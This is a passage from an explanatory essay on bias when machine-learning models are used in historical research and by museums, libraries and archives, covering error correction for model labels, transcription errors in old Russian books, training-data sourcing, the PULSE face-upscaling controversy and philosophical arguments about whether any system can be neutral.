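Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel argue in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) that historical research is especially exposed to this problem. Models learn mostly from recent text, so they tend to make more mistakes on older, more foreign and more difficult sources. The team had GPT-5.5 label emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books and compared its labels with their own reading. Accuracy across six emotions was 94%. But any given emotion appears in few paragraphs, so a model can be accurate by answering "no" nearly every time. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.69 out of 1, and for irony it was 0.60.

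Their main example concerns the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. The tax data records each person's gender, but the team pretended not to know it and had a simple program guess from the names. When the program labelled someone a woman, it was right 97.6% of the time. It also labelled 32.8% of the women as men, and their lower incomes pulled down the men's average. Women appeared to earn about 49% of what men earned, when the true figure was about 44%. (On the logarithmic scale that economists use, the gap was -0.713 instead of -0.822.)

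Random mislabelling would shrink the gap too, but a researcher could predict that effect. Errors that depend on period, region or income can shift a result in any direction. Johansen and colleagues cite work in which models that were more than 90% or 95% precise still produced enough bias to reverse a finding.

The remedy is to have experts label a random sample and measure the model's errors on it. For an average, the calculation is

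corrected average = model's average on the unchecked items − model's average error on the checked items

where the error is the model's value minus the expert's. In the example of the letters, experts would find that the model's figure for 1700 is ten points too low, an error of -10, and the corrected figure would be 10 − (−10) = 20%. With a version of this method for regressions and the true gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers, the Stockholm estimate became -0.814, very close to the truth. It was also more precise than an estimate from those 326 people alone.

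The sample has to be random, because experts who label whichever documents are easiest to read will underestimate the errors. Someone must also be able to establish the right answer. The method can't recover letters that nobody kept, so the correction doesn't remove any bias in what the archive preserved.

Omissions are particularly easy to miss in this kind of work. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a project that uses a model to transcribe the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana. The model is mostly accurate, but when it fails it tends to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Death rates calculated from uncorrected transcripts would therefore be too low. If clerks noted deaths in the margin in some years and in the main entry in others, the transcripts could also show a change in mortality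 that never happened.

The team has each page read twice, independently, and records what is on the page separately from what someone has inferred. When asked for biographies of the prisoners, the models kept producing stories of hardship and redemption, whatever the prompt, although the registers mostly record reoffending, transfers and fever. Sanjurjo says the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records remain "largely unmeasured".

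### Research that models do well

Several historians report that the models of 2026 do substantial archival work well. Mark Humphries, a historian of Canada, had spent many hours trying to work out who drew an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model identified the artist in 22 minutes. The model found a reference to a little-known source in a paper archive and correctly predicted that this source would confirm its answer.

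Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, wrote to say that he and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had reached the same answer as the model two years earlier, identifying the man as Chabot. They had done the work for a museum exhibit and put nothing online. Humphries (2026) credits them in *The Implications of Fast History* and reasonably argues that the task must resemble real historical work, since two professionals had taken it on. Their independent result also makes the model's answer more credible.

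Models can also do tedious work on a large scale. Humphries had GPT-6.2 Astra correct an 8,000-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 images. It used the book's arithmetic to find errors, since a misread price would produce a wrong total. An earlier post on his blog, *Where Do Stochastic Parrots Go When They Die?*, describes a database of about 150,000 vaudeville reviews that took a few days to extract from some 24,000 pages. Graduate students had needed several years for a 10% sample. The correction that Johansen and colleagues recommend would suit the labels in such a database, especially for comparisons between decades.

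These successes don't contradict the failures Waddington reported, because the tasks differ. The daybook has totals that must add up, and the sketchbook had one artist, whose identity a document could confirm. A user has no comparable way to check whether an answer about forestry has left something out. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026), the historian who tested talkie, makes a similar distinction. He reports that GPT-6 Astra found the French alchemical text behind a Latin passage by Isaac Newton, apparently for the first time. He thinks models suit problems where the evidence is fully digitised and, above all, where someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer.

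Even the best models have gaps in their knowledge. Clifford asked Claude Fable why a labour group won the 1898 election in West Ham, near London. It gave the standard explanation and missed the argument of his own book, which stresses a water shortage. It guessed that the environment had played a part but suggested flooding rather than drought. Once he gave it the book, it summarised the argument within minutes and raised an objection that no reviewer had made.

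A model can only do this with sources that someone has digitized. Yale had scanned the sketchbook, and the Internet Archive already held the vaudeville magazines. The Havana registers were available to a model because Yaimara Izaguirre, a historian at the University of Havana, photographed them page by page in a city where power cuts can last for days.

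## Museums, libraries and archives as suppliers and users of models

Museums, libraries and archives usually decide which historical sources to digitise and how to describe them. AI companies train models on this material, and these institutions have begun using models to write new descriptions. A prejudice in an old catalogue could therefore pass into a model and reappear in new descriptions, in different words.

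### One fern's route into a model and back

Foka and Griffin (2024), in *AI, Cultural Heritage, and Bias*, argue that bias passes from collections into datasets and then into the platforms that use them, and that AI may amplify it. Old plant labels show how this might happen. In the American Alliance of Museums' *Improving the Search* (2025), Madeline Schill and Kathy Jones of Harvard give the example of Mount Jefferson in North Carolina, which used to be called Negro Mountain. Most of the pressed plants that botanists gathered there date from that time.

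Suppose one of the specimens is a fern from the 1930s. The botanist chose it over the plants around it and wrote the mountain's old name on the label. A cataloguer may have added a remark. Decades later someone digitised the fern but not the specimens in the next cabinet, copying the label word for word, as is normal in fast digitisation. The museum then published the record. A student who now searches for "Mount Jefferson" won't find the fern.

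An AI company might then copy the record into a training corpus. A model trained on it could repeat the old name without explanation, or fail to connect the fern with Mount Jefferson. If the museum later used that model to write catalogue descriptions of its specimens, the next company to copy the catalogue would be training its own model partly on the earlier model's output.

Researchers have measured some of these steps. Kizhner and colleagues, whom Foka and Griffin cite, measured bias in the digitised collections on Google Arts and Culture in 2021. Others have since counted one museum's pictures in a training dataset and the mistakes models make when transcribing old books. The movement of machine-written descriptions from catalogues into later models is so far only an argument, because Foka and Griffin did not trace any examples.

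Researchers tested how an image model depicts heritage objects by asking DALL-E 2 for a kouros, an archaic Greek statue of a naked young man who stands with his left leg forward and his arms at his sides. One of the figures looked female, and another wore something like a Corinthian helmet. These are clear errors, though two pictures can't show how often the model makes them.

Foka and Griffin's second test is less convincing. They asked DALL-E for a German medieval map with Jerusalem at its centre and compared the result with Heinrich Bünting's map of the world as a clover leaf. Bünting published that map in 1581, after the Middle Ages, and they hadn't asked DALL-E for a clover leaf. They also object that the place names were not in German, but the Ebstorf map, a medieval German map with Jerusalem at its centre, is in Latin.

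Neither test shows where the errors came from. The model may have been trained on too few photographs of kouroi, museums may have captioned them badly, or the model may have been too weak to use what it had learned.

### Books from Harvard

Some institutions deliberately supply text to AI developers. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents a dataset of 242 billion tokens from books in Harvard Library. The text comes from Google Books scans, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported work on the dataset with unrestricted gifts.

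The dataset is almost as large as talkie's corpus, but it equals only about 4% of the text that the larger Olmo 3 model processed in pretraining. The comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently. A single library could therefore supply most of a vintage model's training text, but its books would probably have little effect on a general chatbot unless the developer repeated them many times in training.

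A book could enter this dataset only if a Harvard librarian had chosen it for the collection, Google had scanned it, and it was in the public domain, which excludes nearly everything recent. University libraries mostly buy what scholars need, so a legal treatise was more likely to be included than a cheap song sheet. The librarians were trying to build a good library for Harvard, and they could not have known that people would one day use the books they chose as a sample of human writing to train models.

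### The Tate's pictures in a training dataset

Other institutions become suppliers without deciding to. The Tate, a group of British art museums, put its collection online to widen access to art, and hoped online visitors would later come in person. Itävuori (2025), in *The Computational Approach to Aesthetics*, looked for the Tate's pictures in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images. The non-profit LAION compiled the dataset from web pages, and it became training data for Stable Diffusion.

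The full dataset was offline because it contained illegal material, so Itävuori searched LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of about eight million entries. He found 354 images with addresses on the Tate's website. J. M. W. Turner painted 32 of them, and only nine of the 125 artists were women. Fourteen works dated from the 1700s, 147 from the 1800s and 132 from the 1900s. The other 61 had no date in their captions.

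Itävuori says these figures largely reflect the Tate's collection, but this doesn't seem to be true of Turner. The Tate holds about 37,000 of his works and sketches and has digitised most of them, while its website shows a total of just over 77,000 pictures. Turner should therefore account for at least a quarter of the pictures, but he accounts for only 9% of those in LAION-Aesthetic. We would need to know women artists' share of the pictures on the website to tell whether the dataset made an existing imbalance worse.

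LAION's method of selecting images may have disadvantaged Turner's many sketches. A program scored every image from 0 to 10 for how much people would like it, and the selected subset favours images with high scores. The program was trained on human ratings of about 250,000 photographs, mostly from an online competition for amateur photographers, and 230,000 AI-generated images. It gave a photograph of apples from a website about bird feeders a score of 8.19. The program works much like a reward model, except that its raters judged pictures.

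Average ratings hide disagreement, as reward scores do. Researchers who build programs that learn from these ratings often remove divisive pictures from the training data, because they consider the average ratings of those pictures less reliable. Itävuori argues that this makes image generators conservative, and notes that Vincent van Gogh's contemporaries derided his work. A program trained on their ratings would have scored his work low.

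The worry is reasonable, but Itävuori did not test it by training a model with and without the scores. The study found the Tate's pictures in the dataset but did not measure how they affected Stable Diffusion. They made up about one entry in 22,600, so their direct effect was probably tiny. The same paintings may appear more often, however, because a search for the Tate's web address would miss copies on other websites.

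### Finding the old words

Museums can look for prejudice in their own records before anyone else copies them. Veronika Post, a data science student working with Schill and Jones, wrote scripts that searched 1,098,484 records from the Harvard University Herbaria for eight derogatory terms in the fields for places and remarks. The search took minutes. Schill and Jones don't report how many records it found, so their work doesn't show how common these terms are.

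They used only plants from the United States, because "negro" is also the ordinary Spanish word for "black". A list of words can't tell the two uses apart, and it misses prejudice that contains no slur. If a curator wrote that a chief had "generously presented" a mask that soldiers took, no list of slurs would flag the sentence. The Harvard team plans to try more advanced methods on the remarks in art museum records, including sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a text. Sentiment analysis might also miss the sentence about the mask, because its tone is friendly.

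Europeana, a European platform for digitised heritage, has a similar project called DE-BIAS, whose tool flags contentious terms in descriptions of objects. According to *‘Slow libraries’ and ‘Cultural AI’* (Breemen and Breemen, 2025), the project consults marginalised communities about the language. This matters because people also disagree about many terms that are not slurs. In 2019, for example, the Amsterdam Museum stopped using "Golden Age" for the Dutch seventeenth century, a term that many Dutch people still consider harmless.

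Flagging an offensive word is more useful than replacing it automatically, because a cataloguer might want to remove the word from a description but keep it in a book's title, which readers need to find the book. Someone still has to decide what to do with each flagged word. When Schill surveyed 16 museums in 2022, they said that disagreement among staff, the lack of one solution for every case, and shortages of time and money kept them from agreeing on a policy.

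### When a model writes the record

Several institutions already use AI to describe their collections. Ontiveros Valdes (2026) reports in *AI can strengthen human connections to museums, report suggests* that the Cleveland Museum of Art uses it to help write descriptions of works for its open-access collection. Anyone can copy an open-access collection, so machine-written text could end up in a later training corpus.

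Breemen and Breemen cite several image recognition errors from a 2020 article by Brendan Ciecko. Systems labelled both a Yoruba terracotta statue from Nigeria and a suit of Japanese armour as "Buddha", and one put leg irons that Australian convicts had worn under "Jewelry" and "Fashion Accessory". Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The leg irons error is visually understandable, because they are metal rings worn on the body, but it can still do harm. The label presents an instrument of punishment as an ornament, and a researcher looking for prison history might never find them.

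The usual safeguard is to have a person check the machine's suggestions. At the Berlin State Library, a tool suggests keywords for new documents, librarians accept or correct them, and the corrections help improve the tool. At the Library of Congress, curators prepare the digital collections for computer analysis, experts write the accompanying descriptions, and users report problems. Foka and Griffin cite both libraries as successes but give no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the checking improves the records, or how often a busy librarian accepts a wrong suggestion.

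### How models misread Russian books

Transcription is easier to measure, because a specialist can establish the correct text of a page. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. The pages came from the National Library of Russia, and nobody had published transcriptions of them online, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

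The main measure was the character error rate:

error rate = (wrong + missing + added characters) / characters in the correct text

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an error rate of 3.36%, or about 34 mistakes per 1,000 characters. The error rates of three conventional OCR systems ranged from 21.55% to 45.96%, so the model is a large improvement for a library that would otherwise use one of them.

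But the models did worse on letters that modern Russian no longer uses, or uses differently. The table gives error rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | All characters | Historical characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36 | 9.83 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.81 | 16.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.14 | 32.00 |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.32 | 15.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90 | 16.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.94 | 42.23 |

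Many of these errors modernise the text. A spelling reform in 1918 abolished several letters, including ѣ, which became е. Models sometimes make the same change to books from the 1700s, so that дѣло ("matter" or "affair") becomes дело. Levchenko traces this to Soviet-era and later editors, who reprinted older literature in the new spelling. Most of the Pushkin and Tolstoy in a model's training data is therefore in the new spelling.

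Some models also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great had removed from ordinary printing in 1708, decades before these books appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, while Claude 3.7 never did. Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as a single style instead of a series of periods.

These errors could mislead a historian of spelling. The letter ї gradually gave way to і during the eighteenth century, and documents from the 1750s to the 1770s contain about eight examples each. Depending on the model, transcription preserved only 2.1% to 30.3% of them. At those rates, the average would fall to between 0.2 and 2.5 per document, and the letter would seem to have nearly disappeared decades earlier than it did. A reader interested only in the books' content would hardly notice, and the modern spelling might even make the books easier to search.

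Levchenko could not inspect the models' training data, so the explanation is a plausible inference. Levchenko also claims that models can't learn which spelling belongs to which period unless their training data includes dates. The study's results cast some doubt on this. A small specialised model that Levchenko had trained on 575 corrected pages reached an error rate of 1.83%, lower than that of any general model. The specialised model had to learn only one period, which is easier than telling several apart, but its result shows that a model can learn the correct letters from suitable examples.

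That figure may make the specialised model look slightly better than it is. The model drafted the transcriptions used as the correct answers, and a person then corrected them, so any mistake the person missed would be scored as correct. All the general models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Levchenko also points out that training a model on historical text requires accurate transcriptions. Scanning errors already weakened talkie. Modernised spelling would be harder to detect because the text looks clean. If a library published such transcriptions as exact copies, a vintage model later trained on them would learn some twentieth-century spellings as eighteenth-century ones.

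### What an institution can do, and what it costs

Cataloguers can keep the original wording and add to it. *Coloniality, Collections and the Responsible Use of AI in Museums and Heritage*, a guide by Tidy, Smith and colleagues from four British universities and the Royal Armouries Museum, explains why simply replacing offensive words is risky. An old catalogue is evidence of how people at the museum thought, and an unrecorded correction destroys that evidence. The guide draws on Tehmina Goskar, who argues that a catalogue should record every change and include some information about the person who made it.

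The record for the fern might then look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the label | Negro Mountain | The collector, 1930s |
| Place today | Mount Jefferson | A curator, 2026 |
| Description of the photograph | Pressed fern with four fronds | A model, 2026. A curator corrected "five" to "four" and approved it |

A student can now find the fern under either name, and a company that copies the record can leave out the machine-written line. But the offensive name stays visible, which may upset visitors and the staff who work with the records every day. The museum could show the modern name first and the label's wording only on request.

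Labour is the larger cost. At one minute per record, checking all 1,098,484 records in the Harvard search would take more than 18,000 hours, or over ten years of one person's work. If a search flagged 5,000 of them, checking those would take about two weeks. A museum can afford only the second job, so in practice a person sees only the records that match the search terms.

Machine-written text is easy to mark when it is new, since the software can add the mark. It is much harder years later, when nobody remembers which descriptions came from a model. The museum also has to include the mark in the data it publishes. If the mark appears only on the museum's web page, a company that downloads the descriptions as a file won't receive it.

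Recording who approved a description makes someone responsible for it, but it doesn't guarantee that the person looked carefully. A curator who must approve 300 descriptions in an afternoon will probably miss errors, and the approval may give readers more confidence than the text deserves. The institution could check for this by inserting some descriptions with known mistakes and counting how many are approved.

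Institutions should also test a model on their own holdings, because an average from elsewhere can be misleading. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate in Levchenko's study ranged from 0.14% on the easiest page to 20.95% on the hardest. A library with mostly damaged or densely printed books might see error rates near the upper end. Testing takes work because someone must first transcribe the pages correctly. Levchenko's published sample has 100 pages and nearly 16,000 words.

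Small institutions may not be able to afford to test the software they use. Foka and Griffin give the example of Sweden, where many collections are small and budgets limited, so museums may buy ready-made software that wasn't trained on anything like their objects. They recommend that institutions share tools, data and expertise, which would spread the cost of testing. This would require museums to describe their objects in compatible ways, and many don't.

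### Asking the people described

Breemen and Breemen want institutions to rethink the process more thoroughly. They borrow the idea of "slow archives" from Kimberly Christen and Jane Anderson, who use slowing down to mean listening carefully and changing who has authority over a collection, not necessarily waiting. An institution might still use AI, but only after the communities its objects came from have had a say in how those objects are described.

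Mukurtu, a platform that began as a project with one Indigenous community in 2007, lets communities add their own account of an object beside the museum's, in their own language and with their own categories. Communities can also attach Traditional Knowledge labels to explain how others should treat the material, for instance by marking a recording for the community's use only. In 2018 the Library of Congress attached such labels to a selected digital collection.

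Two accounts side by side would give a model more to learn from than a single corrected one. But labels work only if the people who copy the data respect them. Breemen and Breemen cite Christen and Anderson's complaint that large websites that gather records from many institutions often copy inaccurate or offensive descriptions and ignore the communities' rules. A company that collects billions of pages automatically seems even less likely to read the labels.

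Consultation takes time on both sides, and a small community may hear from dozens of museums at once. A community that considers a song sacred may prefer that no model ever learns it, even if the model then knows less about that community than about others. An institution that takes consultation seriously has to accept such a refusal. The refusal may surprise people who want more representative models, such as Talkie's critics, who want the missing voices of the past to become easier to find. Writing about African heritage in French museums, Mathilde Pavis and Andrea Wallace similarly argued that the communities of origin should decide what to digitise.

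### Whether to use a model at all

Tidy and colleagues go further and say institutions should always be free to decline AI. They argue that AI depends on exploited labour, data taken without permission and ways of classifying people that date from colonial rule, so using it conflicts with museums' efforts to deal with their own colonial past. They don't rule out using AI, but they ask museums to start with a purpose, involve the people affected, examine the data, consider the environmental cost and be wary of depending on large technology companies.

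Their objection applies to some tools much more than others. Post's scripts helped a museum find racist language without using a generative model or sending anything to a technology company. The guide itself approves of a project at the Regency Town House in Brighton and Hove, where visitors reveal historical interior designs with hand gestures. The project runs on an ordinary computer with a webcam. More of the guide's objections apply to a museum that pays a large company to write its object labels.

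Declining to use models has drawbacks too. The fern stays hard to find if no one has time to add the modern name, and people who can't visit the library can't read a page that nobody has transcribed. Declining also doesn't keep a museum's material out of training data, as the Tate's pictures show, so the museum would still be a supplier.

A middle course is to begin with small trials. The Museums Association's *Cultural sector must ‘urgently find collective voice’ on AI* (2026) reports on a project in which 32 people from 16 British cultural organisations experimented with AI in 2025. The participants recommend trying AI first where little is at stake, and improving an institution's data before expanding its use of AI. A herbarium, for example, might add modern place names to its data before using a model to describe anything.

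Ontiveros Valdes describes a report in which Remuseum, a research project at the Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art in Arkansas, argues for adopting AI in museums. Remuseum's director, Stephen Reily, says the opportunities turned out to be less about cutting jobs than about "strengthening human connections to museums and art". The report recommends five uses: commissioning artists who work with AI, raising funds, communicating with the public, training staff and personalising visits. The Detroit Institute of Arts, for example, uses AI to connect its databases so that staff can find information more easily.

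The Detroit system is a relatively safe choice because it draws on what the museum already knows, and staff can check its answers against the original records. But it won't correct a prejudiced record and may expose more people to it. The evidence that these uses benefit the public is weak. The Frye Art Museum in Seattle uses AI to keep its writing style consistent, and web traffic from repeat visitors rose by 20%, but Ontiveros Valdes notes that other factors could explain the increase. The report draws on a meeting of representatives from only seven American museums.

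### What visitors want

In the American Alliance of Museums' 2025 survey of museum-goers, people explaining whether they trusted museums often raised AI as a worry without being asked about it. They feared it would get facts wrong, replace knowledgeable staff or exploit artists' work. One suggested saving it for "office memos". These comments don't measure how many visitors share the concerns.

The American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* includes a January 2026 poll in which 2,045 US adults were asked which of four statements best described their expectations.

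| Expectation | Share |
|---|---|
| People write everything, including emails | 43% |
| AI may write emails and general website text, but not exhibition text | 29% |
| AI may suggest ideas for exhibition text, but not write it | 19% |
| Staff may use AI whenever they want | 9% |

Ninety-one percent of respondents did not want AI to write exhibition text. The survey options left out a common arrangement that some of them might have accepted, in which a model writes a draft and a curator corrects it. Caution with labels is reasonable in any case, because museum labels were among the tasks on which models most often distorted contested history.

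In response to a second question, 45% of people said they always wanted to know when a museum used AI to write something, and another 36% wanted to know about uses such as exhibitions but not about emails or general website text. Labelling machine-written text would satisfy both groups and is one of the cheapest measures open to a museum.

Neither question covered transcribing books, tagging photographs or searching for slurs. The American Alliance of Museums acknowledges that people might accept AI for some behind-the-scenes work, such as identifying specimens. Museums can't assume that opposition will fade as their audiences change, because younger adults were more likely than older ones to expect people to do all the writing.

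## Whether any system can be neutral: the arguments

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. It returned the face of a white man. PULSE also produced white-looking faces from pixelated photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). AI researchers spent the next week arguing about whether to blame the data or the algorithm.

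### How PULSE finds a face

A blurred photograph leaves out most of what makes a face recognisable, so many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture. A light brown pixel, for example, could come from dark skin in bright light or pale skin in shadow. The largest enlargement that *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) tested turns a 16 by 16 pixel image into a 1,024 by 1,024 one, so each original pixel has to become 4,096 new ones. Earlier programs tended to produce something like the average of the faces that would match the blurred picture, which looks smooth and smudged.

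PULSE searches for a single sharp face instead. It relies on StyleGAN, a generative model from the chip company NVIDIA that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. PULSE starts with random numbers, has StyleGAN draw the face, shrinks it and compares it with the blurred photograph. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. A face passes if

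difference between the shrunken face and the blurred photograph ≤ 0.001

This test accepts any face that matches the low-resolution image when shrunk, even if it belongs to the wrong person, so the result depends on which faces StyleGAN can generate and how easily the search finds them. NVIDIA had trained StyleGAN on Flickr Face HQ, a collection of photographs mostly of white people. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

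After the outcry, the team tested several explanations for the bias and added the tests to the paper. PULSE searches only the region where StyleGAN's faces look realistic, but changing that region made no apparent difference. PULSE found a fitting face for 79.2% of Black people and 83.4% of white people, counting any face that fit, including a white face for a Black person. That gap was too small to explain the bias. Restarting the search from many random points didn't seem to help either. The team concluded that PULSE had inherited the bias from StyleGAN.

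The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model, also starting from random points but with his own search method, and found more varied faces for the Obama photograph. He told The Verge that millions of faces probably fit and that nobody can judge an algorithm from a few samples. That limit applies to his own pictures too, but they do show that StyleGAN could generate faces for this photograph that PULSE had not returned.

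### The data or the algorithm

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that if someone trained the same system on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. According to Synced (2020), Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing. She also wrote, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to VentureBeat, the organisers of a major computer vision conference called her tutorial on the subject "required viewing for us all".

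LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause of bias. The Gradient, which collected the exchange, quotes him listing five causes: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and its deployment. He considered data the main cause in modern systems because they learn their own features, which engineers used to design by hand. His preferred remedy was to show the model each category equally often during training. Another researcher pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice.

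LeCun's Senegal example is probably right, but it also supports his critics. If PULSE were trained on Senegalese faces, it might make white people look Black. The training data would explain which group everyone resembled, but people outside that group would still lose their features. Whether that loss is unavoidable depends partly on how PULSE searches for a matching face.

Some evidence suggests that balanced data would help. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) tested PULSE with a generator trained on a set of pictures, half of which showed cats. PULSE then seemed to represent the groups in proportion, except when the input was a single pixel. But balanced data differs from representative data. A dataset that matched the population of Britain would be mostly white, and a model trained on it would probably work better on white faces.

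Some critics had a broader complaint about the people who build such systems. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, said the team was negligent not to test for this before the release. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, worried that blaming data relieves designers of the duty to examine their assumptions. More recently, in The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026), the computer scientist Hugues Bersini objected to calling AI racist because this absolves the developers, "who are the only ones truly responsible".

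### How a 70/30 split becomes 100/0

An algorithm can exaggerate a skew in its data even if its design isn't prejudiced. For example, a language model might learn, correctly, that the next word in a story about a nurse's boss is "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely word, every story will have a male boss.

Developers can control this with a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 effectively makes the software always pick the most likely word.

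| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Picking the most likely answer produces the fewest mistakes, which is a respectable reason to do it. For example, a set of 100 blurred photographs might show 70 white people and 30 Black people, with no clue to which is which. A program that always draws a white face gets 70 right, and all 30 of its mistakes affect Black people. A program that draws white and Black faces at random in a ratio of 70 to 30 gets about 58 right and makes about 21 mistakes in each group. Choosing between these programs means deciding whether the number of mistakes matters more than who is affected by them.

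During the PULSE dispute, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with data on the whole American population, a model trained to minimise squared errors would make almost everyone look white, while one trained on absolute errors might produce more Black faces. In the simplest case, the opposite happens. If white counts as 0 and Black as 1, the best single guess for the 100 photographs under squared errors is the average, 0.3, while under absolute errors it is the median, 0, which ignores the minority completely. El Mhamdi was still right that the choice of measure affects the result.

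PULSE doesn't look for the most likely face, so this arithmetic can't fully explain the Obama picture. But experiments on other systems confirm that the procedure matters even when the trained model stays the same. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) examined language models that fill in a text's words in varying order, sometimes several at once. On prompts where one model, LLaDA, rated a male and a female protagonist about equally likely, it wrote about a man 55% of the time when filling in one token per step and 80% of the time when filling in four, which is faster. A rule that settled the gender first kept the share at 51% to 52% even at the faster speed. For image models, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the number of steps used to produce a picture could amplify or reduce a bias in the same model.

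### Mitchell: learning requires preferences

LeCun said he was not talking about inductive bias, a learner's preference for some general rules over others. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without any such preference can't go beyond the examples it has seen.

An archive might use a program to sort postcards into early and late ones by whether each card is in colour, has a stamp and has handwriting. These three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of card. A rule classifies each kind as early or late, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Once an archivist has labelled five kinds, eight rules still fit. For each unlabelled kind, four of those rules give "early" and four give "late". Even after seven labels, two rules still fit, and they classify the eighth kind differently.

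A program that treats every rule that fits its labelled examples as equally good can only guess the labels of new examples. To do better, it needs an assumption that the labels don't supply, such as that simple rules are more likely to be right.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't deal with groups of people or political views. LeCun argued that choosing between standard types of neural network won't by itself favour certain kinds of people. Others doubted that the two kinds of bias can be separated so neatly, since what a system learns depends on how its data, architecture and training procedure interact. A preference for simple rules can hurt a minority if one simple rule fits most people and a more complicated one would fit everybody, but whether this happens has to be checked case by case.

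Mitchell's argument therefore rules out a model that generalises from data alone, but it doesn't by itself rule out neutrality in any of the four senses that matter for AI: value-freedom, and neutrality of aim, treatment and outcome. A preference for simple rules is not a moral judgement, and it may not favour anyone.

### Rudner: how much evidence is enough

An older argument challenges value-freedom more directly. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make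 value judgements as scientists, not just in their private lives.

He thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were too weak. One is that scientists choose which problems to study, and another is that they are human and have prejudices. Critics could reply that the choice of problem comes before the science, and that a good scientist tries to reduce prejudice. Popular versions of the claim about algorithms often resemble these arguments, for example when they rest only on the fact that people with opinions wrote the code.

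Rudner's own argument applies well to the filters on a chatbot. Consider a request for a Nazi document that might come from a historian or from someone who wants to make propaganda. Let p be the probability that it comes from the propagandist, H the harm of helping that person, and R the harm of refusing a historian. Refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × R

which is the same as

p > R / (R + H)

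If refusing a historian and helping a propagandist are equally harmful, the filter should refuse a request when the probability that it comes from a propagandist is above 50%. If helping the propagandist is nine times as bad, the filter should refuse when that probability is above 10%, and it will refuse many more historians. Better data can improve the probability estimate, but it can't determine how bad each mistake is.

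The main objection is that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging whether the evidence is strong enough. This reply isn't very convincing, because a forecaster can say that rain is 70% likely without first judging that the evidence for exactly 70% is strong enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

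The objection helps AI companies less than it helps scientists. A base model comes close to only reporting probabilities, because it assigns one to every possible next token. But a user receives words, and someone has to choose the rule for picking them. Rudner's argument therefore implies that no system that acts on uncertain evidence can be value-free. Such a system can still be neutral in how it treats different cases, because a filter can use the same threshold for requests about Nazi and Soviet documents.

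He also didn't think value judgements made objectivity hopeless. He wanted scientists to state precisely which judgements they had made and which others they could have made. For a filter, that would mean publishing the threshold and the reasons for it.

### Winner: designs that favour some people

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a technical design can settle a political question, where politics means arrangements of power and authority. His best-known example is Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks. Relying on a biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had built about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses to pass under. Poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, would have had trouble reaching the public park at Jones Beach.

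Historians have disputed this story, and Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, says it "turns out to be counterfactual". That weakens the case for a racist aim but doesn't affect Winner's other examples, several of which involve no bad intention. For example, people long designed buses, buildings and pavements that many disabled people couldn't use, mostly because they hadn't thought about it.

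Winner's most detailed example is the mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner knew of nobody who had claimed that this was a plot.

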